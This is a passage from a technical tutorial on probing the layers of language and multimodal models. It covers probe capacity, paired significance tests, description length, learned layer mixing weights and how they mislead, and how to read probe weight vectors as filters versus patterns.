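A linear probe can miss information that a layer contains. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. But the larger probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its advantage could come from memorisation.

Small probes are better for comparing layers. Every layer's hidden states are computed from those at layer 0, so a large enough probe that read all the tokens at layer 0 could in principle repeat the model's computation and find the answer there. We would then learn little from its accuracy about how the layers differ.

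If a task needs a nonlinear probe, Hewitt and Liang's results suggest making it very narrow. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, but lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most common remedy, didn't reliably help.

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe often makes little difference. Jeon and colleagues found that a hidden layer added more than three points in at most one of 18 cases. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.961 and a nonlinear one 0.969 on one model, while on another they scored 0.804 and 0.852. A linear probe can therefore supply the main curve, with a small nonlinear one as a check, and the researcher should report if only the nonlinear probe works.

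### Error bars and plateaus

For a probe with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for an accuracy of 0.90 on 1,000 items it runs from roughly 0.88 to 0.92. Accuracies at neighbouring layers often differ by less than that.

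They can still differ reliably, because both probes face the same test items and mostly fail on the same ones. A paired test looks only at the items where they disagree. Suppose layer 14 scores 0.900 and layer 15 scores 0.912. If $g$ is the number of items that only layer 15 gets right and $l$ the number that only layer 14 gets right, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{g-l}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_d = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

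With $g = 20$ and $l = 8$, the difference of 0.012 has a standard error of 0.0053, and luck alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. With $g = 66$ and $l = 54$, the accuracies are the same as before, but the standard error doubles to 0.011, so the gap is only weak evidence that the layers differ. Testing all 31 neighbouring pairs among 32 layers would also, on average, produce one or two gaps that pass the 5% threshold by luck.

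These formulas assume independent items, which tokens from the same photograph usually aren't. A thousand tokens from 50 photographs provide much less information than a thousand photographs. With several tokens per photograph, it's better to resample whole photographs with replacement, recompute the accuracy difference between the two layers each time, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty in that difference.

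When several layers score too closely to separate, a range describes the result more accurately than a single peak. Rahul and colleagues report each peak along with the earliest layer within one standard error of the best score and the unbroken run of layers that reach at least 95% of that score. For speech sounds, the peak was layer 11, the earliest layer within one standard error was 10, and the run covered layers 8 to 11. For the speaker's gender, the peak was layer 8, but the run stretched from layer 1 to layer 33.

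The 95% rule becomes too generous when chance accuracy is high. If a two-way probe peaks at 0.60, 95% of that is 0.57, which loses almost a third of the improvement over chance (0.50). Taking 95% of the margin above chance instead gives a cut-off of 0.595.

### When every layer is near 100%

Accuracy can't rank layers when the probes score about 100% at all of them, as with Hua and colleagues' modality probe, which scored 0.999 at layer 0. Four other measures can still distinguish these layers.

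Log loss uses the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. If the probe at one layer always gives that label a probability of 0.60 and the probe at another always gives it 0.99, both are 100% accurate on a two-way task, but the average loss is 0.74 bits at the first layer and 0.014 bits at the second. When a probe separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the training loss, so the loss on new examples depends heavily on the penalty $\lambda$.

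Description length measures how much data a probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Voita and Titov imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits a small first block with no help from a probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and the items divided into blocks $B_1, \ldots, B_S$, the total cost in bits is

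$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of items in the first block and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. Sending ten equally likely colours for 1,000 photographs without a probe costs 3,322 bits. If the probe learns the colours from the first 20 photographs, the other 980 cost very little. A layer where it needs 500 photographs gives a much longer code, even if both reach 100% in the end.

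At ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173, so description length could be used to identify the real task when accuracy could not. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. Changing the seed swapped the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but their description lengths, 96 and 115 kilobits in the main run, stayed well apart.

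Description length favours layer 1, whereas selectivity favoured layer 2. The two studies used different probes, but the measures also treat word recognition differently. A label has a short code if it is easy to learn, even if the probe learns it by recognising the word. Easy word recognition lowers a layer's selectivity. Description length is the better guide to where a label is most accessible, with the control task as a check on how much the probe relies on recognising words.

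A cruder version of the same idea is to train each layer's probe on 10, 50 and 200 photographs and see which layers reach good accuracy with the fewest. The number of examples can also change which type of probe is best. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found that a probe limited to three dimensions did better than full logistic regression with up to 200 labels but worse with 500 or more, so every layer should get the same type of probe and the same number of labels.

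The last option restricts the probe to one direction, found by subtracting the average hidden state of the other cars from that of the red ones. The probe scores each new example by how far it lies along this direction. Because it is so restricted, it succeeds only where the two groups differ in a simple way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used this probe to choose among 32 layers, selecting the one with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, or the earliest if several tied.

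### A study that changes the question

A basic accuracy curve measures the probes on only one wording of one prompt. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee also tested their dog-breed probes on altered prompts. They chose breeds from ImageNet because probes would classify broad categories too easily to reveal small changes in the hidden states.

Every training prompt was the yes-or-no question "Does this image show an animal?" Yu and Lee kept only photographs for which the model answered with a confident yes. They then altered the prompt in three ways and kept only cases where the model gave the expected answer to both the original prompt and the altered one.

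| Change | Example | Expected answer | Probe accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature" | Yes | Stable in layers 1–4, about 40% lower at layer 13, then recovers |
| Meaning | "animal" becomes "plane" | No | Falls in the middle layers and stays low |
| Answer format | Yes/no becomes 1/0 | 1 | Rises from layer 12 to 15, then falls |

Yu and Lee infer four stages. Layers 1–4 bring in visual information regardless of the question. Layers 5–11 combine it with the wording of the question, although the paper elsewhere extends this stage to layer 13. They infer that layers 12–15 determine the answer because the probe transfers increasingly well there between two prompts that require the same decision but differ in how to express it. From layer 16 onwards, the model prepares the specific word it will output.

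LLaVA-Next-LLaMA-3-8B showed a similar pattern, despite using about four times as many image tokens and different training data. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy under changed wording stayed high only in the first layer, and accuracy under the changed format rose from layer 10 to layer 20. Yu and Lee attribute the shift to the architecture of the underlying language model. But Qwen2-VL also has a different tokenizer, different training data and a different way of encoding images, so comparing three models can't isolate the cause.

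The altered prompts add something that a plain curve lacks. They show at which layers the question's wording changes the hidden state enough to disturb a probe that reads the picture. They don't show that the breed has become less readable. Suppose that replacing "show" with "feature" adds the same vector $\delta$ to the last token's hidden state for every photograph. The probe's scores become

$$W(h + \delta) + b = (Wh + b) + W\delta$$

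Each breed's score shifts by a fixed amount. If the shift favours beagles, the probe starts labelling most dogs as beagles, even though the hidden states separate the breeds just as well as before. Training a fresh probe on the reworded prompt would show whether the breed can still be read from the hidden states. Subtracting each prompt's average hidden state before applying the old probe would show whether a constant shift explains the drop.

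A simpler explanation for the early layers is that their probes may have had little accuracy to lose, because accuracy on the original question had risen only slightly by layer 2.

The evidence for the stage at layers 12–15 is the most indirect. Deciding whether a dog is an animal doesn't require its breed, and the answer to the training question is always yes, so none of these probes measures the decision. A probe trained to predict the answer, using questions whose answers vary between photographs, would test that stage more directly.

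## Reading learned weights over layers

A layer profile for Gemma 4 12B takes 49 separate probes, one for each decoder layer and one for layer 0. Another design uses less compute by training a single probe on a weighted sum of all the layers and learning each layer's mixing weight along with the probe. Researchers often treat a high mixing weight as a sign that the layer holds the information. This is risky because the weight also depends on the size of the layer's vectors and on what the other layers contain.

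### One probe for every layer

For the token at position $i$, the probe reads

$$\bar{h}_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a_k}}$$

Training adjusts one number $a_\ell$ per layer. The softmax on the right turns these numbers into positive weights $s_\ell$ that sum to one, and $\gamma$ scales the weighted sum of the layers. With ten car colours and Gemma 4 12B, a linear probe has 38,410 parameters, and mixing the layers adds 50 more.

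*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced this formula to improve performance on language tasks. It also introduced ELMo, the small language model on which Hewitt and Liang later tested their control tasks. On a reading-comprehension test, ELMo's top layer alone scored 84.7, a plain average of its three layers scored 85.0, and learned weights scored 85.2. Learned weights also beat the average by 0.2 points on the other two tasks compared. If equal weights do almost as well as learned ones, the training data may not determine the weights very precisely.

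The same paper describes a penalty that pulls the weights towards equal values. A strong penalty can therefore make the weights nearly equal even if some layers are much more informative than others.

In a linear probe, $\gamma$ is mathematically redundant, since doubling it and halving the probe's own weights leaves every prediction unchanged. It can still affect training. When Peters and colleagues removed it from a model that used only ELMo's top layer, training failed completely on one task.

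### Locating grammar in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used mixing weights to find where BERT, a text-only model with 24 layers in its larger version, holds different kinds of information. They froze the model and trained probes on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

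They summarised each task's weights by their centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by $s_\ell$:

$$C = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 10, 12 and 16 give a centre, or weighted average layer number, of 12.8. A higher centre has been interpreted to mean that higher layers capture the information the task needs.

The weights can't show at which layer a probe first gets an example right, so they also calculated cumulative scores. They trained one probe on layer 0, another on a mixture of layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up the stack. If $A_{\le \ell}$ is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to $\ell$, the gain from adding layer $\ell$ and the expected layer are

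$$\Delta_\ell = A_{\le \ell} - A_{\le \ell-1}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose a probe for the car's colour scores 0.20 on layer 0, 0.60 when layer 10 joins the mixture, and 0.90 when layer 14 joins. The expected layer is (10 × 0.40 + 14 × 0.30) / 0.70 = 11.7. The formula excludes the probe's score at layer 0, so a good guess from the question's wording doesn't affect the result.

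Both summaries put the main tasks in the same order, with parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline in the expected sequence. The 12-layer version gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Weights for grammatical tasks tended to concentrate in a few layers, while those for two of the semantic tasks were close to uniform.

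In a 24-layer model, the choice of summary could shift the answer by about ten layers. For many tasks, the largest cumulative gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The paper attributes the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow clues. For instance, a probe on layer 0 alone labelled 89% of parts of speech correctly.

In the car example, cumulative scores better match the original question, which was to find the first layer where text positions carry the colour. These scores attribute a fact to the earliest layer where it becomes readable, even if it becomes much easier to read at a later layer.

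The order also didn't hold for every sentence. In one about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, the probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. At later layers, the probes identified it as the thing being smoked and then relabelled it as an organisation, meaning the team. This suggests BERT revises an early reading using later information. But each layer's prediction came from a separately trained probe, so some of the change could come from differences between the probes.

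Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and left open whether other models follow the same order.

### Weights come from the training examples

Mixing weights are fitted parameters, so they describe only what helped on the training set, whereas an accuracy curve can use test examples. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) study two 12-layer models, one Dutch and one multilingual, and stress that the weights do not indicate how important a layer is for unseen data.

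Their cumulative scores show how this can go wrong. Adding a layer should never lower the score, because the probe can give the new layer a weight near zero. But adding some of the later layers did lower test accuracy, which suggests that the probes had overfitted by giving those layers weights that suited only the training set.

Such a drop also distorts the expected layer. In the car example, if adding layer 30 lowers the score by 0.05, the expected layer falls from 11.7 to 10.3. A drop in score near the top of the stack makes the information seem to appear earlier.

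De Vries and colleagues compared two datasets with text from different genres and found mostly the same weight curves for parts of speech and for grammatical dependencies. The curves were also fairly smooth, even though the probe was not given the order of the layers. This is good evidence that the weights are repeatable and not just noise, but weaker evidence that they measure information, because a difference in vector size between layers would also repeat across datasets.

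They found another problem with giving each layer only one number. At some layers, the accuracy of a single-layer probe fell while the cumulative score rose, so the new layer seemed to add information that earlier layers lacked and lose some that they had. Probes on the second half of the layers confused nouns with adjectives much more often but made some other confusions less often. Similarly, red could be easiest to read at layer 12 and grey at layer 18, and a single weight for each layer would not show this difference.

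### Comparing weights with single-layer scores

The strongest evidence against treating mixing weights as a measure of layer importance comes from Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*. They tested 33 speech models on 15 tasks, keeping each model frozen and training a small predictor on a weighted sum of its layers. The weighted sum performed well. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, a widely used speech encoder, it reduced the error rate for speech sounds from 28.4% with the last layer to 5.7%.

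They then checked whether the layers with high weights also performed well alone. They normalised every layer's vectors, so that differences in size would not affect the weights, and retrained the weighted sum. They also trained predictors on individual odd-numbered layers, skipping the even-numbered ones to save computation. For five tasks, they calculated the rank correlation between a layer's weight and its performance. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

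| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Recognising speech sounds | 0.39 |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.49 |
| Recognising emotion | 0.37 |
| Converting speech to another person's voice | −0.69 |
| Removing noise from speech | 0.71 |

The first three correlations are statistically significant but weak. Squaring them shows that the ranking of the weights accounts for only about 14% to 24% of the variation in the ranking of the scores. For speaker identification, the weights did not identify the best layer in either of the two large models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely.

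In voice conversion, the worst layers tended to get the highest weights. The system has to repeat what one person says in another person's voice, so it needs vectors that carry the words without the original speaker's identity. Yang and colleagues explain that including layers rich in speaker information lets the original voice leak through and misguides training. This may be an extreme case of the problem de Vries and colleagues describe. If the system learns from recordings of the target speaker, speaker information does no harm until after training, when the system has to convert someone else's speech.

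These correlations come from speech encoders and could be higher or lower in multimodal decoders such as LLaVA or Gemma. The comparison also assumes that a layer's weight should match how well it does alone, but a layer that is mediocre alone could earn a high weight by supplying information the others lack. The weights may therefore still be informative, but the result rules out using them in place of single-layer scores to save compute.

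Learned layer weights sometimes agree with probe accuracy. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared three language model designs and found that the weights for sentence parsing were largest at or near the layers where linear probes parsed best. They left out the weights for semantic roles, which were close to constant because of a penalty needed to keep training stable.

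Other researchers ask whether a weighted sum of layers performs better than one well-chosen layer. In principle, the sum should never do much worse, since it can put nearly all its weight on that layer. When it does, training has produced weights that are poor or don't generalize to new data, and there is little reason to treat them as measures of each layer's importance.

A single layer fairly often beats a weighted sum of layers. Yang and colleagues found that the best single layer did so on voice conversion in every model they tested layer by layer, and on some other tasks in some models. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Best Practices for Applying Speech Foundation Models*, predicted how well people with hearing loss would understand recordings. They tested five speech models with two kinds of predictor, one that took a weighted average of layers and one that combined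 them using attention. A single layer gave the best result in nine of the ten model-predictor pairs. The exception was Phi-4-Multimodal with the weighted average. That model also accepts images and text, but this test gave it only speech.

The best layer was in the middle for two of those models, later for two, and earlier for Phi-4, where the layers differed little. The comparison somewhat favours single layers unless the layer is chosen using validation data.

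However, *Unifying Model and Layer Fusion for Speech Foundation Models* (Shih and Harwath, 2025) cites earlier work in which weighted sums beat single layers on most tasks. The paper's own method, which combines neighbouring layers with learned convolutions, beat the weighted sum in 19 of 20 comparisons across four models and five tasks.

The weighted sum may be weak because it adds layers dimension by dimension. Shih and Harwath (2024), in *Interface Design for Self-Supervised Speech Models*, suggest that unrelated features from different layers "collide" when they occupy the same dimension. In line with this, replacing the weighted sum with convolutions generally helped more in larger versions of the models, which have more layers. The weighted sum still performed worse when it was given a bigger predictor, with about as many extra parameters as the convolutions.

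A simple example of a collision uses a linear probe. Suppose that in some dimension, red cars have the value +1 at layer 10 and other cars have −1, and that the signs are reversed at layer 20. A probe trained on either layer alone classifies every car correctly. If the two layers have equal weights, they cancel and the sum is always 0. Training therefore has to give one layer more weight, and the other gets a low weight even though a probe could tell which cars are red just as easily from that layer.

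### Three ways to get the wrong layer

Suppose layers 10 and 30 contribute equally to a probe's prediction, but the vectors at layer 30 are ten times as long. Equal contributions require

$$s_{10} \times 1 = s_{30} \times 10, \qquad s_{10} + s_{30} = 1$$

so the weights are 0.91 and 0.09. The centre of gravity is 10 × 0.91 + 30 × 0.09 = 11.8, although the average layer by contribution is 20. Decoder layers keep adding to the residual stream, so vectors often grow with depth, and this would push the centre towards the early layers.

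In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) argue that a high mixing weight on the embedding layer of XLNet, a text model, was making up for that layer's short vectors. Earlier researchers had concluded from the mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on this layer for coreference. When Fayyaz and colleagues measured vector lengths for 500 tokens, those at the embedding layer were far shorter than at any other layer. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Large, which has tiny values and received an extremely large weight, although it contained little useful information.

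Redundancy causes a different error. If layers 14 and 15 hold the same vector $v$, then

$$s_{14} v + s_{15} v = (s_{14} + s_{15})\, v$$

and only the total affects the prediction. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 all work equally well. If training starts from equal weights, ordinary gradient descent keeps the two equal, simply because of where it started. Neighbouring layers in a residual stream hold similar vectors, so this could also explain some of the smoothness in the curves that de Vries and colleagues found.

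Redundancy also makes it hard to tell the layer that computed a fact from the layers that only carry it. If layer 5 writes the car's colour and the next fifteen layers pass it along unchanged, training might spread the weight evenly over layers 5 to 20. The centre of gravity would then be 12.5, even though the colour was written at layer 5.

The last prompt token is an extreme case of this problem, because its vector at layer 0 is the same for every picture. Suppose the probe reads the colour entirely from layer 20. Moving half the weight to layer 0 and doubling $\gamma$ adds only a constant to the scores, which the probe's own constants can cancel. The predictions stay the same, but the centre of gravity drops from 20 to 10.

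The third failure comes from reducing the weights to a single number. If half the weight is on layer 2 and half on layer 30, the centre of gravity is layer 16, which has no weight. This could happen if the question's wording hints at the colour in early layers and information from the picture becomes readable only much later. De Vries and colleagues note that the centre matches the peak only when the weights are roughly bell-shaped.

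| Weights over layers 0–32 | Centre | Standard deviation | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on layer 16 | 16 | 0 | 5.0 bits |
| Half on layer 2, half on layer 30 | 16 | 14 | 4.0 bits |
| Equal on all 33 layers | 16 | 9.5 | 0 bits |

Tenney and colleagues reported the measure in the last column alongside the centre. It is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more concentrated. A probe whose weights start equal and don't change during training would also produce the bottom row, so a centre near the middle needs particular care to interpret.

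Fayyaz and colleagues calculated the centre of gravity from single-layer scores instead of mixing weights. They measured each layer by compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by their description length with one. By this measure, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA, a third text model. Vector size can no longer distort the result through the mixing weights, but layers with no information still pull the centre towards the middle of the network, because their compression is 1, not 0. If compression is 5 at layer 10 and 1 at the other 32 layers, the centre is 15.4. Subtracting 1 from every compression value before averaging gives the correct centre of 10.

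Forcing the weights to concentrate doesn't solve these problems. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that nonlinear probes tend to learn diffuse weights under softmax, and replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can set a weight to exactly zero. If two layers have $a$ values of 1.5 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.82 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives them 1 and 0. The sparsemax plot is therefore tidier partly because of the choice of function.

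### Giving each layer its own filter

The weighted sum makes one set of probe weights work for every layer. The alternative is to join all the hidden states end to end and give each layer its own table of weights $W_\ell$. A penalty can then remove whole layers:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \log p\left(y_m \mid h_m^{0}, \ldots, h_m^{L}\right) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \lVert W_\ell \rVert$$

Here $\lVert W_\ell \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights for layer $\ell$. The single-layer probes in the previous section used a squared penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero. The unsquared penalty, called a group lasso, can set all of a layer's weights to zero at once. Gradually raising $\lambda$ removes more layers, and the researcher can record which ones remain as long as the validation score does not drop much.

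This design avoids collisions. In the earlier example with reversed signs, $W_{10}$ and $W_{20}$ can have opposite signs, so the probe can use both layers.

A probe on the joined layers needs much more data than one on a weighted sum. For ten colours in Gemma 4 12B, it has about 1.9 million weights. Shih and Harwath compared the two approaches on the speech encoder HuBERT Base, using a weighted sum with 13 parameters and joined layers followed by a learned projection with 7.7 million. Joining the layers gave a slightly higher error rate with ten minutes of training speech per language (43.2% against 42.9%), but a lower one with an hour (34.3% against 35.2%).

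Vector size still matters, but its effect is the opposite of that with mixing weights, which would make a layer with short vectors look more important. Here, a layer with vectors a tenth as long needs weights ten times as large to make the same contribution, so it incurs ten times the penalty and is more likely to drop out.

Redundancy also remains a problem. If layers 14 and 15 are identical, the penalty is the same however a set of weights is split between them, so it favours neither layer. A layer can also receive large weights because of information other than the colour. With $W_{20} = -W_{10}$, the probe reads $h^{20} - h^{10}$, which is what layers 11 to 20 added to the residual stream. Layer 10 is useful only because subtracting $h^{10}$ removes what was present before layer 11.

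### A procedure for using mixing weights

1. Leave out any layer whose vector is the same for every example, such as layer 0 at the last prompt token.
2. Put the remaining layers on the same scale, using only the training set.
3. Choose the learning rate and penalty on the validation set, and report any penalty on the mixing weights.
4. Repeat the training with different splits and different random starting weights.
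5. Plot the weights from every run across all layers. Give the centre of gravity only as a supplement.
6. Drop one layer at a time, retrain the probe, and measure the change in its score on held-out examples.
7. Plot single-layer scores from the same splits next to the weights.

For the second step, scaling each vector to length 1 may not be enough. Part of a hidden state can be large and nearly constant across examples, and dividing by the total length then shrinks the part that varies with the colour. It is safer to subtract the layer's average vector $\mu^\ell$ and divide by the typical length of what is left:

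$$\tilde{h}_m^{\ell} = \frac{h_m^{\ell} - \mu^{\ell}}{r^{\ell}}, \qquad r^{\ell} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \lVert h_m^{\ell} - \mu^{\ell} \rVert^2}$$

This divides the whole layer by one number, so the relative sizes of its dimensions don't change. Standardising each dimension separately suits single-layer probes, but here it would rescale the dimensions differently in each layer, making the layers harder to read with one shared set of weights.

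The learning rate can change the result a lot. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a weighted sum of HuBERT Base's layers identified 67.4% of speakers correctly at the default learning rate and 81.4% at a higher one. The starting weights can also change the result because a probe that learns mixing weights, unlike a single-layer logistic regression, can reach different solutions on the same data. If weight shifts between layers 14 and 15 from run to run while accuracy stays the same, the two layers are probably redundant.

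Dropping one layer at a time can miss information that is redundant across layers. Suppose the full probe scores 0.92, and still scores 0.92 when either layer 14 or layer 15 is dropped. Neither layer looks important, but dropping both might lower the score to 0.70, so it makes sense to drop blocks of neighbouring layers as well. Because the layers are removed only from the probe's input and the model runs normally, this test shows which layers the probe relies on, not which layers the model uses.

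Retraining the weighted sum without each layer in turn takes as many runs as fitting a probe to each layer, so the weighted sum loses its main advantage. Where the two plots differ on which layer makes the colour most readable, the single-layer scores are more reliable because they measure readability directly on new examples. The weighted sum is more useful for testing whether the information is spread across layers. If it clearly beats the best single layer on held-out photographs, different layers probably contain different parts of the information the probe uses.

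## Reading the weight vector inside a layer

Every probe in a layer profile has a weight vector as well as a score. For a probe that separates red cars from other cars in Gemma 4 12B, the vector has 3,840 coefficients at each layer. Even when the probe is accurate, it can be badly misleading to plot the length of this vector against depth, as researchers plot mixing weights, or to treat its largest coefficients as the dimensions that store the colour.

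### A longer weight vector doesn't mean a better layer

Suppose the hidden states at layer 20 are exactly ten times as large as those at layer 10. Since

$$w^\top h = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\,w\right)^{\!\top} (10\,h)$$

a probe at layer 20 can give every photograph the same score with weights a tenth as large. An unpenalised fit finds those smaller weights. The norm (length) of the weight vector falls by a factor of ten, and the accuracy stays the same.

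Standardising each dimension removes this difference in scale, but the norm still has no fixed meaning. Once a probe separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the training loss. Without a penalty on their size, the weights grow without limit, so the final norm depends on when training stopped.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed Chameleon-7B, a model that turns images into tokens from the same vocabulary as its text. The probes used hidden states of 4,096 numbers to distinguish 250 navigation puzzles from 250 logic expressions, and scored 100% at all 32 layers. Without a penalty on the weights, none of these probes has a finite optimal weight norm, so their norms can't be compared across layers.

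A hard-margin classifier keeps its weights finite in a different way. It uses the smallest weights that give every red car a score of at least 1 and every other car a score of −1 or less. The gap between the two groups is then $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide. A norm of 1 means a gap of 2, and a norm of 10 means a gap of 0.2, so the groups lie closer together in the layer with the larger norm.

When the groups overlap, the weight can instead grow as they move apart. For example, if two equally common, normally distributed groups have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ along one dimension and their means are $\Delta$ apart, the best logistic weight is $\Delta/\sigma^2$.

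In Janus-Pro, for example, image vectors can be much longer than text vectors. The model has separate routes for understanding and generating images, both leading into the same decoder. On the understanding route, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the average text vector at layer 0 had a length of 14. The average image vector had a length of 131 with random pixels and about 114 with photographs.

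Two average vectors of lengths 14 and 131 must be at least 117 apart. If they were the only points to separate, a hard-margin probe would need a norm of at most 2/117 = 0.017. If both averages had length 14 and were at right angles, it would need a norm of 0.10. The smaller norm results from the length of the image vectors and does not measure how easily a probe could decode what the images show.

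Scale can also change abruptly with depth. In Qwen3-VL, the distance between the average text and image vectors was 19 to 37 in layers 0 to 5, and at least 786 from layer 6 onwards. The norm of a modality probe could therefore fall about twentyfold from one layer to the next with no change in accuracy.

### Large coefficients on empty dimensions

Brain researchers ran into a similar problem with classifiers that read electrode recordings and brain scans. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with an example that applies equally well to hidden states. Let $s$ be the signal, here the redness of the car, and let $n$ be a nuisance, such as the brightness of the photograph. Two dimensions of the hidden state contain

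$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4. Dimension 1 alone is a poor guide to redness, because most of its variation comes from brightness. Its correlation with $s$ is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. But $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so a probe with the weights $(1, -1)$ reads redness perfectly.

These weights are the filter. Its two coefficients are equally large, yet dimension 2 contains no information about redness, and the probe uses it only to cancel the brightness. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together, gives

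$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the pattern, which correctly shows that dimension 1 changes with redness and dimension 2 doesn't.

A dimension that carries no information about the label on its own can even get the larger coefficient. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two groups differ on average only in channel 1, yet the best classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight. Channel 2 has a correlation of just 0.04 with the label, but adding it raises the classifier's correlation from 0.83 to 0.92 because it cancels noise in channel 1.

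Conversely, a dimension with a small coefficient can still carry the signal. Suppose that $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = s + n$. The best filter is $(1, 0)$, since dimension 1 has a clean copy of the signal, but the pattern is $(1, 1)$. Dimension 2 also carries redness, but using it would not improve the probe. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, add that a fitting procedure may select only one of two equally informative measurements, and that the weights depend partly on the penalty.

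### Calculating the pattern

For a probe with one output, $\hat{s} = w^\top h$, Haufe and colleagues give the pattern $a$ as

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

The version on the right is easier to compute because, for Gemma 4 12B, it needs only 3,840 covariances, whereas the full matrix has 14.7 million entries. For each dimension, the researcher computes its covariance with the probe's score across the examples and divides by the variance of the score. Each number in $a$ is the average change in that dimension when the score rises by one.

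For several outputs, put each output's weights in a column of a matrix $W$. The patterns are then the columns of

$$A = \Sigma W \left( W^\top \Sigma W \right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if no output's score can be calculated from the others. A ten-colour logistic probe with a squared penalty doesn't meet this condition because its ten weight vectors add up to zero. Calculating a separate pattern for each colour is simpler.

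The pattern reproduces the probe's mistakes. If the probe has learned "top of the picture" instead of "blue", the pattern describes position. A pattern can also include features that only correlate with the label. If most of the red cars in the dataset stand in front of a sunset, the dimensions that respond to sunsets will appear in the pattern, even if the probe uses only the car's color.

Filter and pattern point in the same direction when the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels, and hidden states are unlikely to have uncorrelated dimensions either. Unlike an electrode, which has a known place on the head, a hidden-state dimension has no location, so the pattern is usually more useful as a whole direction than as a list of its largest entries.

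Kriegeskorte and Douglas trust accuracy on independent data more than weights. If a probe predicts the colour in new photographs, the hidden states contain information about the colour, whatever the weights look like. Wrong assumptions about the noise lower the probe's accuracy, so they tend to make it miss information rather than detect information that isn't there.

What we can conclude from a classifier's accuracy depends on the test set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a classifier could tell a particular picture of a cat from a particular picture of a dog using only retinal responses. To claim that a brain region distinguishes cats from dogs, we therefore need to test the classifier on cats and dogs that weren't in its training set.

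### The difference of means, and what remains after removing a direction

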